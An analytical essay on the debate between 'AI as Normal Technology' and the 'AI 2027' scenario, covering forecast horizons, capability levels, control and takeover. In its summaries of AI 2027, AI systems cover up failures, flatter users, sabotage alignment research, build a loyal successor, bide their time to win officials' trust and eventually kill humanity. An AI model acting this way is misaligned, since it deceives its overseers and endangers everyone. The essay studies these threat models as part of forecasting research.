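# Time horizons and capability levels in rival forecasts of AI: how far "normal technology" and takeover scenarios conflict

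## The two accounts and the four limits on a forecast

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about what it will do to society and how soon. Two texts from April 2025 have come to stand for opposite ends of that disagreement. "AI as Normal Technology", by two computer scientists at Princeton, compares AI with electricity and the internet and expects its effects to unfold over decades. "AI 2027", by five authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems slip out of human control at the end of 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. The two forecasts are partly rivals, but they often describe different years and machines of very different ability, so finding the claims that can't both be true takes some sorting.

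### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the concept is coherent as people usually mean it. They intend "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat AI. The prediction matters most here, because a rival forecast cannot contradict a prescription.

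The "normal technology" account expects slow change because a laboratory result must go through several steps before it changes people's lives. Researchers invent a method, developers build products on it, people learn to use the products, and then firms, professions and legislatures adapt to the new way of working. The later steps make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, including the changes that people and organisations make to use it. A better model speeds up the first step much more than the others.

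Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that Epic, a supplier of medical records software, built to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in practice it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which reveals the diagnosis in old records but doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make it. They argue that because of errors like this, and the regulation that guards against them, the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind the research. Elsewhere, habit is the main thing slowing adoption. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

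Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to keep control of AI, and expect controlling it to take up a growing share of human jobs. Control here means limiting what an AI system can do by means outside it, such as monitoring and restricted access, while alignment means making the system's own aims and behaviour match what people want. In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also think there are few real-world tasks on which AI could far outperform trained humans, as it has in chess. They predict it will not do so in political forecasting or in persuading people to act against their own interest.

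They are not sceptics about AI in the ordinary sense, because they place their expectations for its effect on work toward the aggressive end of what economists in the field expect. They present their whole account as the median outcome, without probabilities, and decline to describe what comes after the world it depicts.

### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes a very different form. It is a story about two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which is close behind. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the group's material to make it readable as a story. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote the scenario one period at a time, building each on the last.

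The plot of AI 2027 depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do it faster. The multiplier in the scenario is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to its speed without AI help. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 by March 2027, when coding is fully automated. It reaches 10 by June and about 50 by September, when a system named Agent-4 outperforms every human at AI research. The gains would be larger if the company had more computing power for experiments.

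In AI 2027, Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can test honesty only in narrow areas where somebody can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore ends up with the aims that score best, which differ from the ones its makers wrote down. The safety team finds only circumstantial evidence of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment work when researchers add random noise to them, as though part of their capacity had been going into sabotage. Probes of the system's internal activity also keep detecting deception and takeover as topics. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to go on using the system, with DeepCent two months behind.

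The story splits there. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a real chance of keeping control. Two years of robot factories and a sham treaty with China's AI follow. In mid-2030, the joint successor to the two countries' systems releases biological weapons and kills nearly all humans. AI 2027 also has a shorter slowdown ending, in which the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose written reasoning people can follow. The resulting superintelligence is aligned to a small committee, which happens to use its power largely for good.

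From here on, "takeover scenario" means an account in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Only the race ending fits this definition. The slowdown ending leaves a very small number of people in control, which AI 2027 treats as a danger in its own right.

*AI 2027* states its goal as predictive accuracy but also calls its story one of many possible futures. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the group's modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland, another of the five, explained why they chose a detailed story. A vague story is more likely to be true, he said, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses to think through, so the group aimed for as much plausibility as the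 level of detail allowed.

### How the exchange went

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025 and *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April, but neither was a reply to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor timed *AI as Normal Technology* for a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they say the dates were close by coincidence.

Alexander gave the first direct answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, his group's research organisation, some time before September 2025. He disputes six theses: that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that strict speed limits bind AI progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that "speculative" risks form a separate category that deserves low priority, and that distant risks need no preparation. But he thinks the largest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement.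 His group expects AI to enter a loop of it sometime in the next 2 to 10 years and to come out so capable that the other side's calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added a line to *AI as Normal Technology* pointing readers to their new guide. In the guide they decline to answer Alexander point by point, because they think he talked past them and they would only talk past him in return. They do explain why they wrote so little about recursive self-improvement, which Alexander considers the crux. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

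Narayanan and Kapoor report that spoken debates between members of the two groups went better than the written ones, as did a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants at the workshop looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who took part, then drafted a joint text, which the magazine Asterisk published in its newsletter on 12 November 2025. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the expectations both sides share for the rest of the decade.

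The joint essay also defines a term that had caused a lot of trouble. It uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, act on its own and coordinate with other AI at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. A system that beats most professionals at most desk work but cannot learn a new job as it goes along does not meet this definition.

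The argument continued after the joint essay. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) was still asking in May 2026 whether AI is normal. Kokotajlo's team has published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as the team's picture of what should happen, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of caution. Because it is a plan, it does not indicate a shift in the group's forecast.

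### Four ways to limit a forecast

Sorting AI worries by when they are expected to arise is older than this exchange, as are objections to it. Researchers in AI ethics used to divide their field into "near-term" problems, such as biased algorithms, and "long-term" ones, such as superintelligence. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected that this division combines four things that can vary independently: how capable the systems are, how far off the impacts are, how certain or speculative the issue is, and how extreme the harm would be. A person can worry about an extreme harm from systems that already exist, or a mild one from systems nobody has built, and neither worry fits well under "near-term" or "long-term".

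A similar separation helps with forecasts. The scope of a claim about AI can be limited in at least four ways: by its dates, the capability level of the systems it covers, the methods that produce those systems, and the kind of outcome.

The easiest limit to spot is the forecast horizon, the latest date a claim covers. "No AI takeover before 2040" has a horizon of 2040 and does not cover 2041. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the similar phrase "time horizon" for a measure of ability, which this report calls task length. It is the working time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. AI 2027 relies on METR's finding that task length for coding doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2024 and every 4 months after that. Doubling every 4 months would raise task length from one hour to eight in a year, though the model may need only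 minutes for work that takes a person eight hours. AI 2027 estimated that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people years. The forecast horizon of that claim is March 2027, and the "years" are task length, which belongs under capability.

Capability level is how much a system can do compared with humans, whatever the date. Forecasters often leave this limit unstated, but a sentence like "we can control AI" makes a different claim at each level. When Narayanan and Kapoor describe people supervising advanced AI, they mean systems far beyond those of 2025 but short of superintelligence. When Alexander grants that control measures are valuable early on, he means for AI close to human level, and he expects the same measures to fail against something much smarter.

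A prediction may hold for one method of building AI and fail for another. For example, the claim that enlarging today's language models will never yield strong AGI doesn't cover whatever replaces them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately avoid this limit in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, which applies the view to every technology called AI. The race ending of AI 2027 depends more on a particular method. In the story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and instead pass long lists of numbers back into themselves. These lists can carry over a thousand times more information than text, but humans can hardly read them. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first systems to automate AI research still think mostly in English that faithfully reflects their reasoning, misalignment becomes much easier to notice and the story turns out "importantly different and more optimistic".

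The last limit is the kind of outcome a forecast covers. A forecast about wages is compatible with almost any forecast about human extinction, at least over a short period. Narayanan and Kapoor say their own economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, and the safety argument is that control is feasible without alignment. For example, someone could expect offices to take thirty years to adopt AI and still fear what a laboratory might do with a single unreleased system.

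Two sides can also seem to disagree more than they do because they measure slightly different outcomes. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, as evidence that AI spreads fast even in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Clinical decisions include far more than second opinions on diagnoses, so both surveys may be roughly right. Neither measures how much AI use changed patients' treatment.

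### When two claims conflict

Two kinds of claim come up again and again in this debate. A date-bounded claim is about what will happen up to a certain date. A capability-conditional claim is about what will happen if systems of a certain ability are built, whenever that is. Take one of each:

- There will be no AI takeover before 2040.
- If anyone builds superintelligence, it will take over.

Both claims can be true. If nobody builds superintelligence until 2050 and it then takes over, the first claim will have held for its whole period and the second will hold too. People who defend these claims against each other might therefore not disagree.

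This gives a test for conflict: two claims conflict only where their scopes overlap and they cannot both hold there. Claims that do not conflict can still constrain each other. Let *S* be the year superintelligence arrives and *L* the number of years from then to a completed takeover, so that takeover comes in the year *S* + *L*. If both sentences above are true, *S* + *L* is at least 2040, so *S* is at least 2040 − *L*. In the race ending of AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the killing comes in mid-2030, which makes *L* about two and a half years. With that figure, the two sentences together rule out superintelligence before about mid-2037. If takeover instead counts as complete once people lose any real chance of stopping it, *L* in the story is close to zero, and the earliest permissible date for superintelligence moves to about 2040.

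A third claim, that superintelligence will exist by 2030, is consistent with either the conditional claim or the date-bounded claim alone, but if *L* is two and a half years or less, the three cannot all be true. Anyone who holds the third claim must then reject one of the other two. Rejecting the date-bounded claim means expecting catastrophe soon. Rejecting the conditional claim means thinking that superintelligence can arrive without taking over, which is a disagreement about the machines themselves rather than about timing.

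Actual forecasts tend to combine date-bounded and conditional claims. For example, Alexander's claim about self-improvement in the next 2 to 10 years includes a date range, but the results he predicts are conditional on self-improvement getting started. A critic could accept either part and reject the other. The normal-technology view is also a mixture. Narayanan and Kapoor say that effects will take decades, but they also say that the limits on AI's power would hold even if AI began to improve itself. That second claim has no date attached, and it directly conflicts with Alexander's conditional claim.

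Waiting will settle a date-bounded claim if the author named a date, but a phrase like "the foreseeable future" sets no deadline. A capability-conditional claim cannot be proved wrong until somebody builds the system it describes, which may never happen. A forecaster whose dates have passed can therefore fall back on the conditional claim and say that it still stands. This is legitimate if the forecaster made the conditional claim from the start, but readers can fairly object if the forecaster added it only after the dates had passed.

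The forecasts' confidence is a separate matter from their scope. When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. That answer and the scenario cover the same outcomes in the same year, and they cannot both come true. But AI 2027 was set in the year its writers considered most likely, with their median estimates later, while Narayanan and Kapoor's answer comes from an account of the median outcome. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year for a breakthrough and still expect it to pass without one, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six. Forecasters can therefore describe incompatible futures while holding beliefs that are much closer together. How close is hard to tell in this case, because Narayanan and Kapoor have not put probabilities on theirs.

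## How far ahead the normal-technology claims reach

Narayanan and Kapoor never name a final year for their forecast. They say in several places what they are not predicting, but they make some other claims without stating a limit. A takeover in 2060 could therefore contradict one of their claims but not another.

### A horizon without a date

AI as Normal Technology makes a prediction about the "foreseeable future", in which transformative effects arrive "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world where AI is "far more advanced than it is today". They do not claim that progress stops there, and they say they do not know what comes after it.

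"AI as Normal Technology" compares forecasting AI today to forecasting at the start of the first Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have imagined industrial life and prepared for it, but they could not have predicted electricity or computers. The paper argues that we can similarly say something about the next stage of AI but nothing about the one after.

The normal-technology forecast runs until the world it describes takes shape, whether that happens in 2045, 2070 or another year.

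In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander reports with frustration that his group could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a percentage chance of transformative AI by any particular date. He therefore turns to their analogy with industrialisation and electrification. These came roughly 50 to 100 years apart, depending on how one dates them, so he suggests that "what comes after" may be that far away too. He calls this a guess and says he can't tell whether they would accept 25 years, or 200.

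The analogy is weak support for the guess, because it is about what people can foresee, not how long they will have to wait. Narayanan's later remarks suggest a shorter wait. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) said that people will have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", which points to the mid-2040s. He also said that factory owners needed about 40 years to work out how to use electricity well. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would be the early 2060s. He did not predict either date, but they give some idea of what "decades" might mean.

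Narayanan and Kapoor offer their account as the median outcome, so faster and slower change should be about equally likely. Their account doesn't specify how much faster change could be, or how likely the extremes are. A reader could accept their median and still think there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI by 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 10%, as they do to all numbers of this kind. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. But for AI catastrophe, they argue, there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. That may be a good reason to distrust other people's numbers, but it also means that their own forecast has a central expectation but no stated range of uncertainty.

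### The military exclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They state this exclusion in their discussion of arms races, where it matters most.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all cut corners in this way because they could push the costs of poor safety onto other people. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show something similar happening with AI. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

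The military does not fit this pattern well. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that AI may be normal in business but not in the military, where others bear the harm and secrecy is the default. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a race under those conditions. Their reasons for calm about companies apply much less to defence ministries, and the two do not claim otherwise.

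Alexander objects in the AI Futures Project reply that military AI cannot be separated from civilian AI. He points out that the most advanced AI in the United States comes from civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google, not from arms manufacturers. He expects military considerations to stop the government from restraining those companies even when it otherwise should. If he is right, leaving out the military also leaves out one of the main pressures on those companies.

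The adopters that matter most in AI 2027 are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The evidence for slow adoption in AI as Normal Technology comes mostly from hospitals, courts and ordinary offices. A hospital could take twenty years to trust a diagnostic system, while an AI company could start using its newest model for research within a week. To that extent, the "decades" in AI as Normal Technology and the months in AI 2027 apply to different users.

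### Claims with no end date

Some of the normal-technology view's most important claims have no such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument for slow impact applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". They think both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, so faster progress in the laboratory does not by itself make either arrive sooner.

Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. The guide to the essay told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it, because its view had never depended on AI hitting a wall. A weak model was therefore no evidence for the view, and a breakthrough the next day would be no evidence against it.

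Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to superintelligence has no date either. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale for ranking species and machines. If the concept is confused, it will still be confused in 2100. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have gained it mostly through technology. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but would count as "superintelligent" beside them. The guide goes further and calls superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". It also claims, without giving a date, that limits outside AI systems would hold even if those systems improved themselves.

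These claims are hard to reconcile with "We do not know". If superintelligence is impossible, then Narayanan and Kapoor know at least that whatever follows their advanced world won't contain it. If they know nothing about what follows, their claim of impossibility should cover only the same period as the rest of the forecast.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology* suggests a weaker reading of Narayanan and Kapoor, in which they do not necessarily reject future superintelligent models, only the idea that such models will arrive in the next few years. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, which gives this reading some support, but the word "impossible" in the guide counts against it.

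Narayanan and Kapoor are better read as expecting people to stay in charge of AI, while taking no position on how capable it will eventually become. They describe loss of control in two steps: AI systems become more capable and so gain power, and then people lose control of the powerful systems. They say the "superintelligence view" gives up on preventing the first step, even for arbitrarily capable systems, and tries to make powerful AI safe through alignment. Their own view is "precisely the opposite". So they think people can keep very capable AI from becoming very powerful, and they set no capability level at which this stops being true.

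The guide describes the core of the thesis as a causal framework rather than any specific impact: a long chain of steps separates a gain in capability from its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. The guide calls AI as Normal Technology "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. But the weak claim does not imply that the effects will take decades. Kokotajlo could agree that AI affects society through a chain of steps and still expect the whole chain to take two years. The forecast of decades needs the further premise that the steps are slow and will stay slow, which is far from tautological.

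### How advanced the "normal" future is

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a future that differs more from today than its title suggests. Machines take over more and more physical and cognitive tasks, and a growing share of human work consists of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "near-total redefinition" of work and compare it to the change that followed the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs were manual labour. Slides for a World Bank conference, based on their work, add the prediction that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does today.

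Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will not be meaningfully more capable than "humans acting with AI assistance". Because the comparison is with people who have AI tools of their own, a system could beat every unaided person at a great many tasks and still count as "normal technology".

The two accounts are therefore closer than their titles imply. The AI that AI 2027 describes for March 2027, which has fully automated coding, would fit fairly easily into Narayanan and Kapoor's advanced world. Agent-4, which outperforms every human at AI research six months later, is much harder to fit in. The accounts differ on when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly such AI will change the economy, but they differ on what AI can become only at some level of capability above that.

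Some readers have asked whether "normal" is the wrong word for a world like this. When machines took over muscle work, most people eventually found work that relied more on their minds. If machines now take over much of that work too, the comparison with industrialisation doesn't show what work people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify AI's tasks and supervise it, but that depends on AI staying worse than people at both, or on people refusing to hand those jobs over.

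The guide to AI as Normal Technology partly concedes the objection to the word "normal". It says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have signalled opposition to treating AI as an exception. According to the guide, "normal" means that society should treat AI as it treats other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. That definition mostly answers the complaint about the title, but it also means that the title offers no reassurance about how capable the machines will be.

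Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, pressed Narayanan on the word "normal" in a 2026 interview for the magazine Persuasion. Mounk said that a technology on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", and he proposed separating the speed of the change from its eventual scale. They agreed on the speed. Narayanan expects the effects to take "decades, not months or years", and he said that which policies make sense depends on the timescale. If AI transformed the economy in a year or two, he said, people would have no time to learn new skills, and governments could only prepare for mass joblessness.

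Narayanan said that many critics accept his timescale but disagree with him about scale. His case rests on what he calls the "decide, execute, deliver sandwich". A software engineer spends perhaps a third of the job deciding what to build, a third writing and fixing code, and a third checking the result, installing it and being accountable for it. AI has shortened the middle part, and the other two have grown to fill the time. He pointed out that AI already writes most code while the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He thinks most cognitive work has the same three parts.

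Mounk asked whether this only reflects the present stage of the technology. AI might learn to do more of the deciding and checking in the next three, five or ten years, and new companies built around AI might be much readier than old ones to let it. The challenge is fair, because Narayanan's claim about scale extends much further into the future than his evidence does. Employment figures from the first few years of coding agents can show that automating the middle of a job does not immediately abolish the job, but not that people will still do the deciding and checking in 2045.

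### Why they will not describe 2035 or 2045

The AI 2027 team have asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035, 2045, or whatever year they think AI will have transformed it. According to the guide to AI as Normal Technology, the team regard the lack of such scenarios as a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the AI 2027 team's worldview.

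Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the view that technology largely determines what happens to society. They think the state of the world in 2045 depends on choices that companies, institutions and governments have not yet made, so a forecaster who knew when AI would reach a certain level still couldn't work out much of the rest. They say these choices make radically different futures possible, "including AI 2027", a scenario that readers often take them to rule out.

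Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they forecast because they think social effects are much harder to predict than technical progress. Their example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo later conceded. Most observers did not expect flattering chatbots to harm some people, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not materialise. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even from the spread of existing capabilities alone.

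Forecasting questions with clear dates also tend to be too narrow, because narrowing a question is the easiest way to make it precise. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance of happening by 2040. The question defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI system could pass those exams without being able to replace a professional in any of those fields.

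These are good reasons not to write a detailed story about 2045, but weaker reasons for giving no range at all. Anyone who says the effects will take decades is already making a claim about the speed of social change, and must have some view on whether 2035 is too early. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander complained that they had given no date and no probability. Their objection to scenarios doesn't answer him, because they could give both without writing a scenario. Their separate objection to probabilities does answer him, but it leaves outsiders with few predictions to score.

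Narayanan and Kapoor track current capabilities through their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, or systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they say they want to make it an early warning system that shows when agents cross the thresholds needed for transformative effects in various fields. They expect those crossings to put much more strain on their claims about non-technical barriers. This would give critics a test based on a capability level rather than a calendar year. If agents cross a threshold and the field changes within a couple of years, the barriers were weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

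### The forecast stops where it does because of fast takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor stop at their advanced world because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a short time, perhaps months or a few years. They therefore see no need or use in imagining anything further ahead. They add that if the advanced world does materialise, people will then be better placed to anticipate what follows.

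The reasoning seems to be that change will be gradual, so people living with advanced AI will have time to see the next stage coming, and nobody needs to describe it today. This depends on there being no fast takeoff. With a fast takeoff, the stage of advanced AI might last only a few months. In AI 2027, six months separate automated coding from Agent-4, which would leave very little time to plan.

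Narayanan and Kapoor end their forecast where they do because of a belief about how fast things will change near the end of it, and Alexander's group rejects that belief. Alexander expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years, so on his view the developments that Narayanan and Kapoor place beyond their horizon fall well inside the foreseeable future. They therefore cannot avoid the disagreement by saying that they were only talking about the nearer period.

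Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement is achieved. The AI Futures Project replies that its model has no such moment either. Growth can be continuous and still extremely steep, so calling it "gradual" doesn't rule out a fast takeoff unless a rate is given. Their rejection therefore rests mainly on the claim that limits outside AI systems will hold whatever those systems do to improve themselves. Their forecast seems modest because it extends only as far as they think they can foresee, but it depends on one of their claims that has no such limit.

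*AI as Normal Technology* also uses an analogy with the Industrial Revolution to justify not looking further ahead, and this reason holds whether takeoff is fast or slow. Nobody in 1780 could have described a computer, however slowly computers were going to arrive. The analogy shows that looking further ahead would be useless, but it doesn't show that we have no need to. It also fits AI imperfectly, because nobody in 1780 was trying to build a computer, whereas AI companies openly discuss recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes AI systems that could fully build their own successors and acknowledges that this might increase the risk of people losing control. Nobody can say in detail what such systems would do, but forecasters can start from a possibility that AI companies already describe.

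A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, takes the analogy further. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new laws against the catastrophic harms of AGI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. This policy conclusion does not follow from being unable to describe a danger in detail.

### "Unless and until"

Narayanan opened his ICML keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026 by claiming that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, that makes AI's later effects look very different from past ones.

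Narayanan's July 2026 claim is more guarded than what he and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They said then that the framework would hold even under self-improvement, and put their doubts in a footnote. The main claim in 2026 includes the exception that the footnote had raised.

He allows that recursive self-improvement might break the framework, but he still doubts that it will. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he said that people should take it seriously but that he was "not particularly losing sleep over it", and he argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

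Even so, the new wording narrows the claim. The race ending of AI 2027 takes place after self-improvement has changed almost everything, so it falls under the exception and no longer contradicts Narayanan's opening claim. The two sides can still disagree about whether the exception will ever apply. His claim about laboratory milestones covers a world with self-improving AI, but it concerns sudden job losses. It therefore doesn't rule out that a system like Agent-4 could gain decisive control of a company and a government while most people were still going to work as usual.

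The exception could also make the claim too easy to defend. If a "discontinuity" is whatever makes AI's effects stop resembling those of past technologies, no evidence could count against the framework. Elsewhere in the talk, Narayanan makes a more definite claim. He says that the last step of diffusion, in which whole industries reorganise themselves around AI, takes decades, and that it has not really started even in software engineering, which adopted coding agents early. If software companies had completely reorganised themselves around AI by 2030, that claim would be wrong, whether or not anyone had noticed a discontinuity.

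Narayanan also said in the keynote that he and Kapoor were turning their essay into a book. In September 2025 they had planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The book would be a natural place to specify how long they mean by "decades".

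## How capable the systems in takeover claims must be

People who warn of an AI takeover also limit their claims, mostly by capability. None of them thinks the chatbots of 2023 could have seized control. But they disagree about how capable a system would have to be, so an argument that answers one of them may not apply to another. In AI 2027, people lose control at about the time superintelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares limit their claim to superintelligence and leave the date open. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worries about systems that could be well short of superintelligence.

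### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the race ending of AI 2027, AI systems reach four milestones in nine months. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines these milestones and estimates the time between them. It assumes that the first arrives in March 2027 and that the company's computing power for training does not increase after that.

| Milestone | Ability | Date in the race ending | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed of algorithmic progress, humans alone = 1 |
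|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's whole job, on the same terms | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human AI researchers | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
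| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

"Vastly better" has a rough numerical meaning here. Measured in doublings, the gap between the machine and the best human professional must be twice the gap between the best professional and the median one. If the best researcher is worth four median ones (two doublings), a superintelligent AI researcher must be worth sixteen of the best (four doublings).

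The definition partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that intelligence is not a single scale, because it compares the machine with professionals one task at a time and doesn't require ranking whole minds. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander adds that rankings can be impossible in close cases and still be obvious in extreme ones. His example is that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a machine so far ahead of people at everything.

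Kokotajlo and Lifland date each step by guessing how long human researchers would need for it on fixed hardware, then allowing for how much AI would speed up the work. For the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, their median guess is 95 years. At 250 times the human pace, that would take about four and a half months. The result is very sensitive to both numbers, which is why the interval for superintelligence stretches past 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

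People in the story are still in charge at the first milestone, a superhuman coder called Agent-3. It flatters its users and covers up failures, but human researchers manage the teams of copies and decide what to study. By September its successor, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher and is working against them. It also runs much of the company's daily business, including cybersecurity. The oversight committee can still stop Agent-4, and does so in the slowdown ending.

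In the race ending of AI 2027, the company starts using Agent-5 in November. By December Agent-5 is advising senior officials and could plausibly stage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it prefers to wait while they trust it with more. People therefore lose control at roughly the last milestone, superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's summary for his readers, has AI pass the human level in mid-2027, so people stay in control for about half a year after that. They keep their formal powers for longer, and AI only later gets the robots and weapons to overpower them.

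The committee makes the decisive mistake before superintelligence exists, when it lets Agent-4 keep designing its own successor. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but not at every task. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible can reject the scenario's ending, but still has to explain what a hostile Agent-4 would do if AI never became much more capable.

In the AI 2027 scenario, most of the economy still looks fairly ordinary in October 2027. AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is well within its historic range.

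Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre. Lifland told AXRP that the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the ones that stayed, and people might notice and rally against it. An AI that stays can use the company's computing power, and later gains the trust of the company and the government. He thinks the AIs could be making basically all of OpenBrain's strategic decisions within months, because they would so obviously be better at it than people.

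A takeover by this route requires trust as well as ability. A system weaker than Agent-5 might get just as far if people hand over authority readily, while even a stronger one might not if they are careful. The number of companies may matter too. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that with three evenly matched companies, only a third of the government might listen to each company's AI. Lifland wasn't sure, because he expects the government to have a favourite.

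### Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

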